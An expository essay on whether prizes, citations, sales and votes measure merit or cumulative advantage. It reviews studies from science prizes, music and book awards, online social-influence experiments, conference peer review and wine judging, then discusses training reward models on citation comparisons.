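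One study matched 4,470 prizewinners with an average of 4.27 non-winners each. The non-winners worked in the winner's discipline and had started publishing within two years of the winner. Up to the year of the winner's first prize, their total publications and citations were within 30 percent of the winner's and had risen and fallen similarly from year to year.

Tian and colleagues then measured the papers' originality in three ways. They counted a paper as novel if its reference list combined earlier work in ways that are rare in the literature. They also measured whether papers connected old ideas with recent ones and how many subjects their citations came from. For most of their early careers, future winners and their matches scored about the same. About five years before the prize, the winners' papers became more original by all three measures. The gap widened until the prize year and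 then stayed roughly constant for the rest of their careers.

This is some of the best evidence that prizes carry information. A machine with only publication and citation counts couldn't have distinguished the winners from their matches, but the juries tended to choose the scientists whose work was becoming more original. The juries must have been responding to the work itself or to something correlated with it. Because the change came before the prize, the prize can't have caused it.

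The differences are small, however. In a preprint of the study, *The Innovative Distinctiveness of Prizewinners and their Networks* (2024), the share of novel papers was 0.3 percentage points higher for winners than for their matches before the prize and 1.5 points higher afterwards. The pre-prize figure averages over the whole early career, including the years without a gap, so it understates the difference shortly before the prize. Even so, with a gap this small, many non-winners must have been more original than the winners they were matched with. Unusual combinations of references are also only a rough measure of merit, since a paper can be original and wrong.

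Tian and colleagues avoid causal claims because nobody assigned the prizes at random. Media coverage, conversations among colleagues and publication records can partly predict the winners. A move to a better laboratory five years earlier, for example, could have made a scientist's work more original and also brought it to the jury's attention. Or a scientist's reputation might have started to grow before the first formal prize and attracted collaborators with new ideas. In either case originality and the prize would go together without one causing the other, so the gap after the prize doesn't show that winning made anyone more original.

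They also interpret the steady gap in originality between winners and non-winners after the prize as evidence against the Matthew effect. The gap was no larger after prestigious prizes than after lesser ones, and the winners' later co-authors were no more distinguished than those of non-winners. These results count against the idea that prizes bring resources that transform a scientist's work. But Merton's claim was about credit, and a scientist can receive more credit for papers that are no more original than before. Testing his claim requires comparing citations to similar papers, as Azoulay and colleagues did.

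The collaboration patterns also suggest that prizes don't go mainly to members of tight cliques. Prizewinners worked with the same co-authors for shorter periods than their matches did, and their co-authors had fewer collaborators in common. These patterns don't rule out help from an adviser or a friend on the jury, because co-authorship data don't include such ties.

### Topics that grow after a prize

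A prize can draw attention to a whole area of research as well as to one person. Jin, Ma and Uzzi (2020), in *Scientific Prizes and the Extraordinary Growth of Scientific Topics*, studied 11,539 topics linked to winners of 405 prizes between 1970 and 2007. They linked a prize to every topic on which its winner had published at least ten papers. They compared each topic with five others from the same discipline whose papers, citations and numbers of scientists entering or staying had grown in the same way for ten years before the prize.

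The prizewinning topics began to outperform the comparison topics the year after the prize. Ten years later, they had 40 percent more papers a year, 33 percent more citations, 37 percent more newcomers and 47 percent more of the discipline's most cited scientists working on them. Citations per paper were only about 8 percent higher, so most of the extra citations came from the larger number of papers.

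Government grants don't seem to explain the growth. Jin and colleagues examined 2,853 topics funded by the US National Institutes of Health and found that funding for these topics was about the same before and after the prize. The topics still grew faster than comparison topics with similar funding. The check covers only one agency, so companies, foundations or other governments could have funded the prizewinning topics.

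It is harder to know whether the prizes caused the growth. Jurors who know a field well may see that a topic is about to grow before its publication counts change, in which case it would have grown without their prize. Growth was greater after prizes for recent research. That could be because a prize directs people to a young topic with many open questions, or because juries that honor recent work are trying to pick topics with a future. Jin and colleagues therefore describe their results as associations. Growth also varied a lot, and only 60 percent of the prizewinning topics outgrew their own comparison topics.

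If prizes cause even part of this growth, citations are harder to use as an independent check on juries. Prizewinning topics might have far more citations ten years later, but some of those citations would exist only because the juries chose those topics. A researcher who treated the higher count as evidence that the juries had chosen well would be partly measuring the effect of the prizes themselves.

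### Playing order in a piano competition

Juries in the arts can't easily compare contenders by citation counts, but chance sometimes allows another comparison. In the Queen Elisabeth piano competition in Belgium, pianists who score well later have more successful careers. They may be better pianists, or the score itself may help their careers. In *Expert opinion and compensation*, Ginsburgh and van Ours separated these two explanations using data from eleven consecutive competitions. The organizers draw the order of performance at random, so it is unrelated to ability, but it was related to the results.

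Suppose pianists in a competition draw their performance slots at random, and 60 percent of those who draw a late slot finish in the top half, compared with 40 percent of those who draw an early one. Later, 35 percent of the late group and 30 percent of the early group get recording contracts. Because the draw is random, the two groups are equally talented on average, so the late group's higher finishes must explain its 5-point lead in contracts. A late slot raised the chance of a top-half finish by only 20 points, so finishing in the top half raises the chance of a contract by 5 / 20 = 0.25, or 25 percentage points. Economists call the random slot an instrumental variable. The method works if the slot affects careers only through the jury's ranking, so it would fail if concert agents in the audience also preferred the pianists they heard last.

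Ginsburgh and van Ours concluded that a high rank helps a pianist's career regardless of ability. The link between playing order and results also means that experts who listened carefully to every performance still gave some pianists better marks because of their randomly drawn place in the order. A reward model trained on the final rankings would learn to give higher scores to performances that happened to come at a good time.

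### Readers who follow the prize

A jury of ten awards the Goncourt, France's best-known book prize, and the vote is close in many years. Lagios and Méon (2021), in *Experts, Information, Reviews, and Coordination*, used the jury's votes in a regression discontinuity. They compared winners with books that came close, controlling for each book's sales before the prize. Winning raised sales by about 350 percent, or 260,000 copies.

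The exact figure is uncertain because only 15 of the 220 books in the data won. Plausible increases range from about 130 to 770 percent. Jury votes also separate winners from losers much more coarsely than grant scores do, since each vote is a tenth of the jury. Still, even at the low end, winning more than doubled a book's sales.

The boost was largest for books that had sold poorly before, and for the best-known books it was too small to distinguish from zero. This suggests that the prize works partly by letting people know a book exists. The prize also seems to help readers settle on the same book so that they can talk about it. Readers can buy the winner for either reason without thinking it is better than the runner-up.

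Many buyers of Goncourt winners were disappointed. The prize brought the books more reviews on Amazon's French site but made each review more likely to be negative. Lagios and Méon think that readers trusted the jury and bought books that were too far from their own tastes. Results for a related prize, the Goncourt des Lycéens, support this explanation. High-school students choose its winner from the same list of books, and their tastes are probably closer to the public's. Their prize also raised sales but had no effect on the tone of the reviews.

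English-language prizes show a similar drop. Kovács and Sharkey's *The Paradox of Publicity* examined thousands of reader reviews of 64 books that had won or been shortlisted for major awards between 2007 and 2011, pairing each winner with a losing finalist. According to The University of Chicago Magazine's *Reading into reviews*, the winners attracted more readers on Goodreads after the announcement, but their ratings fell more sharply than those of the losing finalists, which stayed fairly steady over two years.

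A prize can lower a book's average rating by attracting readers who are less likely to enjoy it. Suppose 100 fans of a genre give a novel an average of 4.5 stars. It wins a prize, and 400 people who don't usually read such novels try it and give it an average of 3.5. Its overall average falls to 3.7, while an equally good finalist that only fans have read stays at 4.5. Kovács and Sharkey tested this explanation by using readers' past ratings to predict how much each person would like a given book. As Chicago Booth Review (2014) reports, the predicted ratings of winners and finalists were the same before the announcement, but the winners' were lower afterwards because the prize had drawn in people who wouldn't normally enjoy that kind of book. Some readers may also think less of a book once it becomes fashionable. When the researchers accounted for both the change in audience and the rise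 in popularity, the negative effect of the prize disappeared.

The prize moved two popularity signals in opposite directions, raising the winner's sales and lowering its average rating. The jury and earlier readers had found the winner and the runner-up almost equally good, but a model trained on sales would wrongly score the winner far higher, and one trained on average ratings would wrongly score it lower.

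### How much is merit and how much is momentum

Comparisons near a funding line come closest to measuring momentum. In the study by Traag and colleagues, about 3 of the 11 percentage points between funded and unfunded applicants, or roughly a quarter, appeared at the line. In the Dutch programme, the jump at the line was €180,000, or 40 percent of the €450,000 funding gap between the best- and worst-ranked applicants. The rest of each gap isn't all due to merit, because reviewers' scores can already reflect a famous adviser, a well-known university or an earlier honor, and a comparison at the line can't remove these influences.

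In the urn, winning the first award doubles Ana's chance of winning the second, which gives a rough benchmark. Dutch applicants just above the line were 2.6 times as likely to win a mid-career grant as those just below. In the 14 other programmes the ratio was about 1.1. Over this one step, an early win therefore helped at least as much in the Dutch programme as in the urn, and very little in the others. The 1.1 figure is probably more typical of research grants because the larger study covers six funders, but the Dutch result shows that a funder can create a strong Matthew effect even when its reviewers score proposals afresh each time.

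Recognition seems to increase later success most when people can't easily judge quality or haven't heard of the work. Older papers by Howard Hughes investigators gained almost nothing from the honor, presumably because other scientists had already formed an opinion of them. New papers gained more, and little-known novels gained enormously. If this pattern is general, recognition is better evidence of merit in a field where experts have had years to test a result than in one where most people choose among things they haven't tried.

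These studies mostly compare people who were already close to success, so their estimates of momentum leave out the advantages that decide who gets that far. Someone who couldn't afford a doctorate, for example, isn't among the near-misses in any of these datasets.

The order of events in a record matters a great deal for inferring merit. Tian and colleagues found that a prize adds information even when researchers have equal records of papers and citations, so the jury's choice deserves some weight. The citations, grants and sales that come after the prize deserve less, because the prize itself may have produced them. A machine that treated the Goncourt jury's decision and the next 260,000 sales as separate evidence of quality would count the opinion of ten people many times.

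## Experiments that vary popularity or reputation at random

Matched comparisons can miss something about the work that the jury noticed. Random assignment avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the work's quality. No one has assigned Nobel Prizes at random, but researchers have randomly varied download counts, votes, small sums of money, awards and the name on a manuscript.

### The same songs in eight worlds

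For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Salganik, Dodds and Watts built a website where 14,341 people could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download the ones they liked. Most came from a site popular with American teenagers and young adults. A fifth of the participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers split the others at random among eight "worlds" and showed them how often earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song. All counts started at zero, so each world was a separate run of the same contest among the songs.

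They ran the experiment twice. In the first run, each visitor saw the songs in a random order. In the second, visitors to the eight worlds saw a single column with the most downloaded song at the top, which made earlier visitors' choices much harder to ignore.

Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its share of downloads among visitors who saw no download counts. This reflects the audience's own preferences, and a music critic might have ranked the songs differently.

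In both runs, downloads were more unequal in each of the eight worlds than among the visitors who chose independently. A song's share of downloads also varied more between worlds than between random halves of the independent group. Salganik and colleagues report in their supplement that each world had about 700 visitors, who downloaded the average song only about 17 times in the first run. With so few downloads, chance alone would have made a song's share vary, but the halves of the independent group were the same size as the worlds, so chance would have affected them just as much. Both the inequality and the variation between worlds were greater in the second run.

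Better songs still did better on average. The best rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Songs of middling quality moved furthest in the rankings. A machine given the chart from just one world could infer with some confidence that the top song wasn't among the worst, but it could infer little about the order of the songs in between.

Visitors in the second run may have picked the top songs because they were the easiest to reach, without caring what other people liked. The first run doesn't have this problem, since its songs were in random positions. But many real websites also sort by popularity, so the second run is probably closer to the records a developer would collect.

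In *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), a follow-up with 12,207 participants, Salganik and Watts reversed the songs' true popularity ranking and showed visitors the false counts. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but this did not hold for the market as a whole.

### One vote at the start

Votes on comments are an even smaller sign of approval than downloads. In *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) ran an experiment on a news site that let users vote comments up or down. They randomly gave some new comments an upvote and others a downvote, and left the rest alone. According to MIT News, the site resembled Reddit, and the experiment covered 101,281 comments over five months.

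The random upvote made later users 32 percent more likely, in relative terms, to give a positive rating (for example, 6.6 users in 100 instead of 5). The extra votes accumulated, and the comments' final ratings were 25 percent higher on average. A random downvote didn't have the opposite effect, because other users corrected it. On a site like this, an undeserved high score is more likely to last than an undeserved low one.

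Pacific Standard's *The Impressive Power of an Upvote on Reddit* describes a similar experiment that the computer scientists Maria Glenski and Tim Weninger ran on Reddit itself. Every two minutes for five months, their program found the newest post and upvoted it, downvoted it or left it alone. They checked the scores of 93,019 posts four days later and found that a single vote had made a big difference. Reddit uses votes to decide how prominently to display a post, so this effect reflects both people's tendency to follow others and the extra exposure an upvote brings.

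### Money, praise, awards and signatures

The sociologist Arnout van de Rijt and three colleagues experimented with giving gifts at random on four websites. The sites were Kickstarter, which raises money for new projects; Epinions, which paid people for product reviews that readers found helpful; Change.org, which hosts petitions; and Wikipedia, where editors give one another awards for good work. Healy (2014), in *success breeds success up to a point*, quotes the researchers' paper at length, and a university press release, *Success really does breed success, unique online experiments find* (2014), gives the results for each site.

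| Site and sample | Random gift | Later success | Without gift | With gift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kickstarter, 200 projects | A donation | Another donation | 39% | 70% |
| Epinions, 305 reviews | A "very helpful" rating | Rated "very helpful" after two weeks | 77% | 90% |
| Wikipedia, 521 editors | An award | Another award within five months | 31% | 40% |
| Change.org, 200 petitions | 12 signatures | Another signature | 52% | 66% |

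The award in the Wikipedia test was the most like a real honor. All the editors in the test were among the most productive 1 percent, so they could plausibly have earned the award, and other editors had no obvious reason to doubt it. The award raised the share of editors who received a further award by 9 percentage points, much less than the 31 points that a donation added on Kickstarter.

Larger gifts did not have much larger effects. In a second Kickstarter test, the researchers gave projects nothing, 1 percent of their funding goal from one donor, or 4 percent from four donors. Later, 32 percent of the projects with no gift received money from someone else, compared with 74 percent of those with one donor and 87 percent of those with four. The difference between one donor and four was not statistically significant.

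Part of this leveling off comes from measuring in percentage points, since a project that already has a 74 percent chance of further funding can gain at most 26 points. Odds have no such ceiling, and the first donor raised them about sixfold, from 0.47 to 2.85, while the next three together multiplied them by 2.4, to 6.7. So the first donor still seems to have mattered most, perhaps because a project with no backers looks like a failure.

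The evidence from Change.org was weaker than the table suggests. Petitions given the 12 extra signatures later collected an average of 2.32 more, compared with 1.74 for the others, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.079). Van de Rijt, Akin and colleagues therefore ran a larger test, reported in *Success-Breeds-Success in Collective Political Behavior* (2016). They posted 400 petitions of their own, all asking American states to tax the rich more, and gave each one 5, 23, 41 or 59 starting signatures from volunteers who supported the cause.

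Most of the later signatures came from people who signed many of the petitions, including one who signed 321. These people are unlikely to have judged each petition separately. When the researchers excluded them, petitions that started with 5 signatures gained an average of 0.47 more, and those that started with 59 gained 0.81. The effect was statistically significant only with these signers excluded, and even then it took about 150 starting signatures to produce one more.

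On Change.org, petitions with almost twelve times as many signatures attracted only 1.7 times as many new signers, whereas in a Pólya urn, having twelve times as many red balls multiplies the odds of drawing red by twelve. But this test isolated the effect of the signature count itself. The petitions had too few signatures to reach the site's list of popular petitions, and the volunteers didn't pass them on to friends. A petition that becomes popular in the ordinary way also benefits from being listed and shared.

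*Reinforcement generates systematic differences without heterogeneity* compares several of these studies and points out that in van de Rijt's four experiments, an arbitrary success multiplied people's later rate of success by a factor that stayed mostly stable over time. On Kickstarter, for example, projects given a random donation collected 2.2 times as many later donations as the others. If people had forgotten the donation and judged the projects afresh, this factor should have drifted back toward 1. A stable factor looks more like what the urn would produce. However, the researchers followed the reviews for only two weeks and the Wikipedia editors for five months, which is very short compared with a scientific career.

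### A laureate's name and a novice's

All of these experiments took place on websites where anyone could vote or give. *Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) tested whether reputation also affects experts reading carefully. Vernon Smith, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2002, and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career research associate, had co-written a finance paper. Smith's work had about 54,000 citations and Inoua's had 42. Both worked at the same institute, so their university's prestige could not affect the comparison.

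A journal editor invited 3,299 researchers to review the paper. Some saw only Smith's name, some saw only Inoua's, and some saw no name. Nobody had posted or presented the paper before, so reviewers couldn't look up who wrote it. They submitted 534 reports.

The author's name affected whether researchers agreed to review the paper. Of those who replied to the invitation, 38.5 percent agreed when it named Smith, 30.7 percent when it named nobody and 28.5 percent when it named Inoua. The difference between the last two figures could be due to chance. To measure the name's effect on the reviews themselves, Huber and colleagues used the 313 reports from people whose invitation had not named an author, so the name could not have influenced who took part.

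| Name on the manuscript | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor revision |
|---|---|---|
| Smith, the laureate | 22.6% | 58.8% |
| None | 48.2% | 23.6% |
| Inoua, the novice | 65.4% | 9.9% |

Smith's name helped the paper and Inoua's name hurt it. When reviewers saw Smith's name, they also gave the paper higher marks on all six of the journal's standard questions, including whether its figures and tables were appropriate, although every reviewer saw the same figures and tables.

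These differences grow when a paper has to satisfy several reviewers. Suppose an editor asks two reviewers and keeps the paper only if neither recommends rejection. If they judge independently, the editor keeps the paper with probability 0.774² = 60 percent under Smith's name, 0.518² = 27 percent with no name and 0.346² = 12 percent under Inoua's. Judged by published papers, Smith would then look five times as successful as Inoua for the same work.

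The disadvantage for a novice may be smaller in ordinary reviewing, where the invitation often names the author. Researchers who knew the paper was Inoua's when they agreed to review it were less harsh than those who found out later. Their reviews were no longer significantly more negative than those of the anonymous version, though Smith's name still gave the paper an advantage.

The experiment used only one paper and one pair of authors. Some reviewers may have reacted to the nationality or ethnicity they inferred from the names, as well as to fame. Smith is also an extreme case, so the experiment shows how large the effect can be but is weaker evidence of how reviewers treat a well-known professor compared with a slightly less well-known one.

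Reviewers who trusted Smith may have had good reason to, because laureates' papers may well be better on average and nobody can check every step of an argument. But the editor already knows who the author is, so a report that partly reflects the author's reputation is less useful.

### Two committees for one paper

Knowing how often a second group of judges would agree with the first also helps show how much a prize or an acceptance reveals about merit. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, has tested this twice by sending about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. In 2014, the committees disagreed about whether to accept 43 of 166 papers, or 26 percent (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021, *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*). In the 2021 repeat, the committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23 percent (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023, *Has the Machine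 Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*).

The committees in 2021 each accepted about 22.7 percent of the papers. If each had chosen at random, they would have disagreed on 2 × 0.227 × 0.773 = 35 percent of them. The real committees disagreed on fewer, but in both years each rejected about half the papers the other accepted. Authors' fame can't easily explain the disagreement in 2021, since the reviewers didn't see the authors' names.

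An acceptance is still informative. In 2021, if one committee accepted a paper, the other had a 49 percent chance of accepting it too, compared with 15 percent if the first had rejected it. Many disagreements concerned borderline cases. When Beygelzimer and colleagues were more lenient about papers that a committee had marked as borderline, disagreement fell from 23 to 16 percent. But on 24 papers, the two committees reached opposite decisions even though each was unanimous.

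The conference also honors a few accepted papers with talks or "spotlights". The two committees chose 29 and 25 papers for these, with only three in common. The other committee rejected 26 of the 54 selections outright, or 48 percent, compared with 51 percent of the ordinary accepted papers. The comparison is rough with so few papers, but knowing that a paper was honored seems to add almost nothing to knowing that it was accepted. Beygelzimer and colleagues note that these choices also depend on whether a paper would interest a wide audience, which may be more a matter of taste.

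Cortes and Lawrence looked for the source of the disagreement by treating each score as a sum:

score = quality that reviewers agree on + reviewer's general leniency + reviewer's own opinion of the paper

The variances of these parts were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27, so after correcting for leniency, about half of the variation in scores was opinion that other reviewers didn't share.

Averaging reviewers' scores should reduce the half of the variance that comes from personal opinion. If three reviewers' personal opinions were independent, the average scores of two committees would have a correlation of 1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27/3) = 0.75. The actual correlation in 2014 was 0.55. One possible reason is that reviewers discuss a paper and move toward one another's opinions, so their scores agree as if they had independently seen the same quality.

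*The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) raises the same problem for a statistical model of reviews at ICLR, another machine learning conference. It cites a study by Kargaran and colleagues in which disagreement among ICLR reviewers fell by 9 to 10 percent after authors replied to the reviews. But at NeurIPS in 2021, the correlation between the two committees' scores rose only from 0.575 to 0.586 between the first and final reviews. Discussion may increase agreement within a committee without bringing its decisions much closer to another committee's. In a large randomized trial by Stelmakh and colleagues, which Huang also cites, the person who opened the discussion had no detectable extra influence on the outcome, so the increased agreement doesn't seem to come from reviewers following whoever speaks first.

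Huang used nearly 135,000 public reviews from 2017 to 2025 to estimate how often a second ICLR committee would reach a different decision. The estimate was 20 to 25 percent, with no clear trend even though submissions grew about 24-fold. It comes from a simulation, not an experiment, and is probably too low. When Huang tested the method against the 2021 experiment, excluding withdrawn papers, it predicted 21.9 percent disagreement, but the actual figure was 26.6 percent.

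### Scores and later citations

Two committees could agree perfectly and both be wrong, for example if they accepted the papers with the longest reference lists. Cortes and Lawrence therefore compared the 2014 scores with the papers' citation counts seven years later. Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. Among the 680 of 1,264 rejected papers that they could trace, it was 0.22. They conclude that reviewers were good at identifying weak papers but had trouble recognizing the best ones.

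The contrast may be less sharp than this suggests. Most accepted papers had high scores, and a narrow range of scores makes any correlation harder to detect. Nearly half of the rejected papers are missing, and those that never appeared anywhere probably had few readers. Citations also depend partly on how often a paper has already been cited. Even so, some rejected papers later received thousands of citations, and one has more than all but two of the accepted papers.

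Among accepted papers, reviewers' confidence in their own judgment predicted citations better than their main score did, with a correlation of 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that reviewers feel surer about clearly written papers, which are also easier to cite. Reviewers' answers to a separate yes-or-no question about whether the paper might have a major impact had a correlation of 0.16 with citations. The reviewers therefore had information about a paper's future citations that their main score did not capture, and a reward model trained only on acceptances would lose it.

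### The same wine three times

At NeurIPS, two groups of people disagreed. *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition* (Hodgson, 2008) tested whether individual expert judges rate the same wine consistently. Each year from 2005 to 2008, 65 to 70 judges, in panels of four, tasted sets of 30 wines that included three samples poured from the same bottle.

Only about 10 percent of the judges consistently placed the three samples of the same wine in the same medal group. Another 10 percent sometimes gave them medals ranging from bronze to gold. The awards depended solely on the wine in only about half of the panels. Like the NeurIPS reviewers, the judges were more consistent about what they disliked than what they liked.

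A later study by Hodgson compared the results of 13 American wine competitions. Goode (2009), in *Are wine competitions reliable?*, quotes its main finding. Of the 2,440 wines entered in more than three competitions, 47 percent won a gold medal somewhere, but 84 percent of the gold medal winners won nothing in another competition.

The second figure sounds worse than it is, because entering many competitions makes a wine more likely to fail in at least one, as well as more likely to win at least one gold medal. If judges gave gold medals to a random 10 percent of entries, a wine that entered six competitions would have a 1 − 0.9⁶ = 47 percent chance of at least one gold. Producers can put the gold medal on the label and leave out the failures. A machine that learned from the labels would then rate almost half of these wines as outstanding, even though the judges had awarded the medals at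 random.

Researchers can also resubmit rejected papers. Of the 680 rejected NeurIPS papers that Cortes and Lawrence traced, 427 had appeared in other conferences or journals. A list of publications doesn't show how many times each paper was submitted.

Unreliable judging differs from momentum, since a judge who changes their mind about a wine isn't following anyone. But it makes early success depend partly on luck, much as the experimenters did on Kickstarter, and others may then respond to that success. At NeurIPS, for instance, whether a young researcher's paper is accepted may depend on which committee reads it, and Cortes and Lawrence warn that employers have started to judge people by such acceptances.

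### From random gifts to real prizes

The experiments show that recognition can produce more recognition without any difference in merit. They don't show how much recognition arises this way when the stakes are high. In the music experiment, the median visitor listened to one song and downloaded none. People choosing among 48 unfamiliar songs with nothing to lose may follow a measure of popularity that they would ignore when choosing a colleague or a laureate.

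However, lower stakes didn't consistently produce larger effects. Signing a petition is free, yet the effect there was tiny. Kickstarter donors spent their own money, and an arbitrary donation still nearly doubled a project's chance of attracting more. Huber's reviewers were researchers who had read a manuscript for a real journal, and the laureate's name cut their recommendations to reject by more than half. Salganik and colleagues expected social influence to be far stronger outside their experiment, where critics, advertising and media attention add to it. Low stakes may exaggerate the effect in some of these studies, but they can't account for all of it.

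National Geographic raised a different concern about van de Rijt's experiments. The researchers gave their gifts at random, but in real life early advantages may go to people who are slightly better. Later recognition would then exaggerate a real difference, as in the urn where Ana was slightly better than Ben. The NeurIPS and wine results suggest that real early successes depend partly on merit and partly on chance, since judges do better than a lottery but often disagree.

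We couldn't tell from even a perfectly measured effect how much of the inequality in real prizes comes from momentum, because that also depends on how much the candidates differ in merit. Suppose half of all candidates get a lucky start, which adds one point to their later recognition, and each point of merit also adds one point. The lucky starts then contribute a variance of 0.25. If merit has a standard deviation of 2 points, its variance is 4, and luck accounts for 0.25 / 4.25, or about 6 percent of the variation in recognition. Now suppose a jury considers only a shortlist of closely matched candidates, whose merit has a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The variance in merit is then also 0.25, so luck accounts for half of the variation, even though a lucky start still adds one point.

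Final juries usually choose from such shortlists, so luck and momentum may matter more in deciding which nominee wins than in deciding who is nominated. *Impact of major awards on the subsequent work of their recipients* suggests a way to measure this directly, while acknowledging that randomizing major awards may seem impossible. An institution could list scientists of similar caliber and draw some of the winners by lot. The list of deserving people is usually very long, so a lottery among them need not lower the standard of the winners.

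## Reward models trained on citations and journal rank

AI developers can't assign citations or journal places at random, so they have to train on existing records of recognition. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) made the largest attempt in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*. They trained one model to predict which of two papers has more citations, then used it as the reward model for a second model that proposes research ideas. They call the ability to judge and propose promising ideas "scientific taste".

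Tong and colleagues define taste through citations. An idea's potential impact is the total number of citations its paper can be expected to receive over all future years, and a model judges well if it can tell which of two papers has the higher total. A model that preferred an excellent paper nobody reads to a weaker but more cited one would therefore be marked wrong. They appeal to the philosopher David Hume, who thought that the shared verdict of good judges could set a standard of taste. Citations are only partly such a verdict, since anyone who publishes can cite, and many people cite what others have already cited.

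### Predicting which paper has more citations

Tong and colleagues started with 2.1 million papers posted through 2024 on arXiv, a website where researchers share their papers. They paired papers from the same narrow subject and about the same date, and labeled the one with more citations as preferred. They kept a pair only if the gap was at least eight citations and at least 30 percent of the higher count. For example, they would not pair a paper that had 30 citations with one that had 22, because the gap of eight is less than 30 percent of 30. This produced 720,341 preference pairs, 83 percent of them in physics.

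The judge is a language model that takes the titles, abstracts and publication dates of two papers, without the authors' names. It writes out some reasoning, then predicts which paper has more citations. During training it produces eight answers for each pair. A correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0, and the training algorithm compares each answer's reward with the average for its group. If six of the eight are right, the average is 0.75, so training makes answers like those six somewhat more likely and answers like the other two much less likely. Unlike a Bradley–Terry reward model, the judge only picks the winner of each pair and doesn't score papers individually.

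The main test used 1,000 pairs of papers that were not in the training data. The citation gaps were wider here, at least 32 citations and at least half of the higher count. The best judge got 82.7 percent right, up from 69.7 percent before training. GPT-5.4, a general model from OpenAI, got 81.6 percent without this training. The best judge's lead of 11 pairs in 1,000 could easily be chance, and GPT-5.4 did better in computer science (87.5 percent against 83.5).

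The best judge's lead over the best general model was larger in an earlier version, whose figures are still on the project page of Tong and colleagues. The judge scored 80.6 percent and the general model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, scored 75.7 percent. General models seem to learn much of this ability from their ordinary training, though training on citation data let a fairly small model match them.

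### Why guessing scores 25 percent

Language models often favor whichever option comes first, so Tong and colleagues showed the judge every pair of papers in both orders and counted an answer as correct only if it was right both times. Under this rule, guessing at random each time scores 25 percent on average (1/2 × 1/2), and always picking the first paper scores zero.

This matters for the most dramatic results, such as the smallest model's rise from 5.3 percent to 61.9 percent. Its starting score was far below guessing, so it must have been choosing mostly by position or failing to give a usable answer. A model that ignores citations and always picks the paper whose title comes first in the alphabet would score about 50 percent, because it gives the same answer in both orders and is right about half the time. The smallest model could therefore have gained about 45 of its 57 points just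 by becoming consistent. The best judge started at 69.7 percent, so its 13-point gain is better evidence that it learned something about citations, though some of that gain may also come from consistency.

### From citations to reviews and online attention

If the judge had learned only the quirks of its citation data, it should fail on other measures. It didn't, as these results for the best judge show:

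| Which paper counts as better | Pairs | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| More citations (main test) | 1,000 | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| More citations, papers from 2025 | 904 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Higher review scores | 611 | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| More online attention | 599 | 78.1% | 86.3% |
| More citations, biology papers | 160 | 65.0% | 70.6% |

Training also improved accuracy by about 12 points on the 2025 papers that appeared after the underlying model's release, so the model had not simply memorized which papers became famous.

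The review scores came from the ICLR conference, and the pairs were easy to tell apart. Tong and colleagues dropped the half of the papers with the least confident reviewers and the half with the most disagreement among reviewers. From the rest, they kept only the top and bottom tenth by score in each year. The median gap within a pair was 6.1 points on a ten-point scale. A judge that can tell the best-liked submissions from the worst-liked may still be little help with borderline papers, on which conference committees tend to disagree.

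The online attention score is a weighted count of mentions in news stories, social media, blogs, patents and policy documents. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't measure scientific quality. The judge may do well on it because good work gets both cited and discussed, but it would do equally well if it had learned which subjects attract attention.

One published example of the judge's reasoning suggests that it predicts popularity. The judge correctly predicted that a paper on an optimization algorithm would receive more citations than one on generating training data. Its reasons included "citation momentum" and the claim that optimization algorithms stay useful while data methods change quickly. This is a sensible way to forecast demand, but it doesn't assess how well either paper achieved its aims. The written reasoning may also differ from the process that produced the answer.

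Tests across subjects gave mixed results. Tong and colleagues' best model gained 6.5 points of accuracy in physics when trained on computer science alone and 16.8 points when the training data included physics, so most of the larger gain depended on having seen physics papers. Another model, Qwen2.5-32B, gained almost as much in physics from computer science alone (18.8 points) as from all subjects together (19.1), although some of that gain may again be consistency. In biology, the best judge gained 5.6 points, which amounts to nine pairs.

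### Authors, institutions and topics

The judge's input doesn't include names, but an abstract can still hint at a famous laboratory or a fashionable topic. Tong and colleagues ran two further tests to see whether such hints explain the results. The first used 541 pairs in which both papers were linked to the same computer scientist and came from the same subject and quarter, so that scientist's fame and university can't explain why one paper got more citations. The second used 245 pairs whose titles and abstracts were especially similar, according to a model that converts text into numbers. Training raised the accuracy of the two main models by 8.3 to 11.8 points in these tests. For the larger model, the gain was roughly the same as elsewhere.

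These controls make it unlikely that the judge relies only on an author's reputation or a broad topic, but they don't show that the remaining differences in citations reflect merit. Two papers linked to the same professor can still differ in their coauthors and publicity, and two on similar topics can differ in how fashionable their methods are. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that the controls can't remove every bias in citations.

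The judge may also be less biased than the individual labels it learned from. In the music experiment, an ordinary song could do well in one world and badly in another through luck alone. If a paper's luck is unrelated to anything in its abstract, the judge can't learn it, because the effects of luck on the labels average out over hundreds of thousands of pairs. Any part of the Matthew effect that correlates with a paper's wording or subject won't average out. For example, if famous laboratories tend to run very large experiments and their fame brings extra citations, the judge will learn to overrate abstracts that describe large experiments, even though it never sees a name.

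### An idea generator and its round robin

Tong and colleagues then used a small version of the judge to train the idea generator. The generator receives the title and abstract of a highly cited paper from 2025 and writes a title and abstract for a follow-up study. It produces several ideas for each paper, and the judge compares every idea with every other, as in a round-robin tournament. An idea's reward is its win rate:

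r(i) = (number of other ideas that idea i beats) / (G − 1)

where G is the number of ideas in the group.

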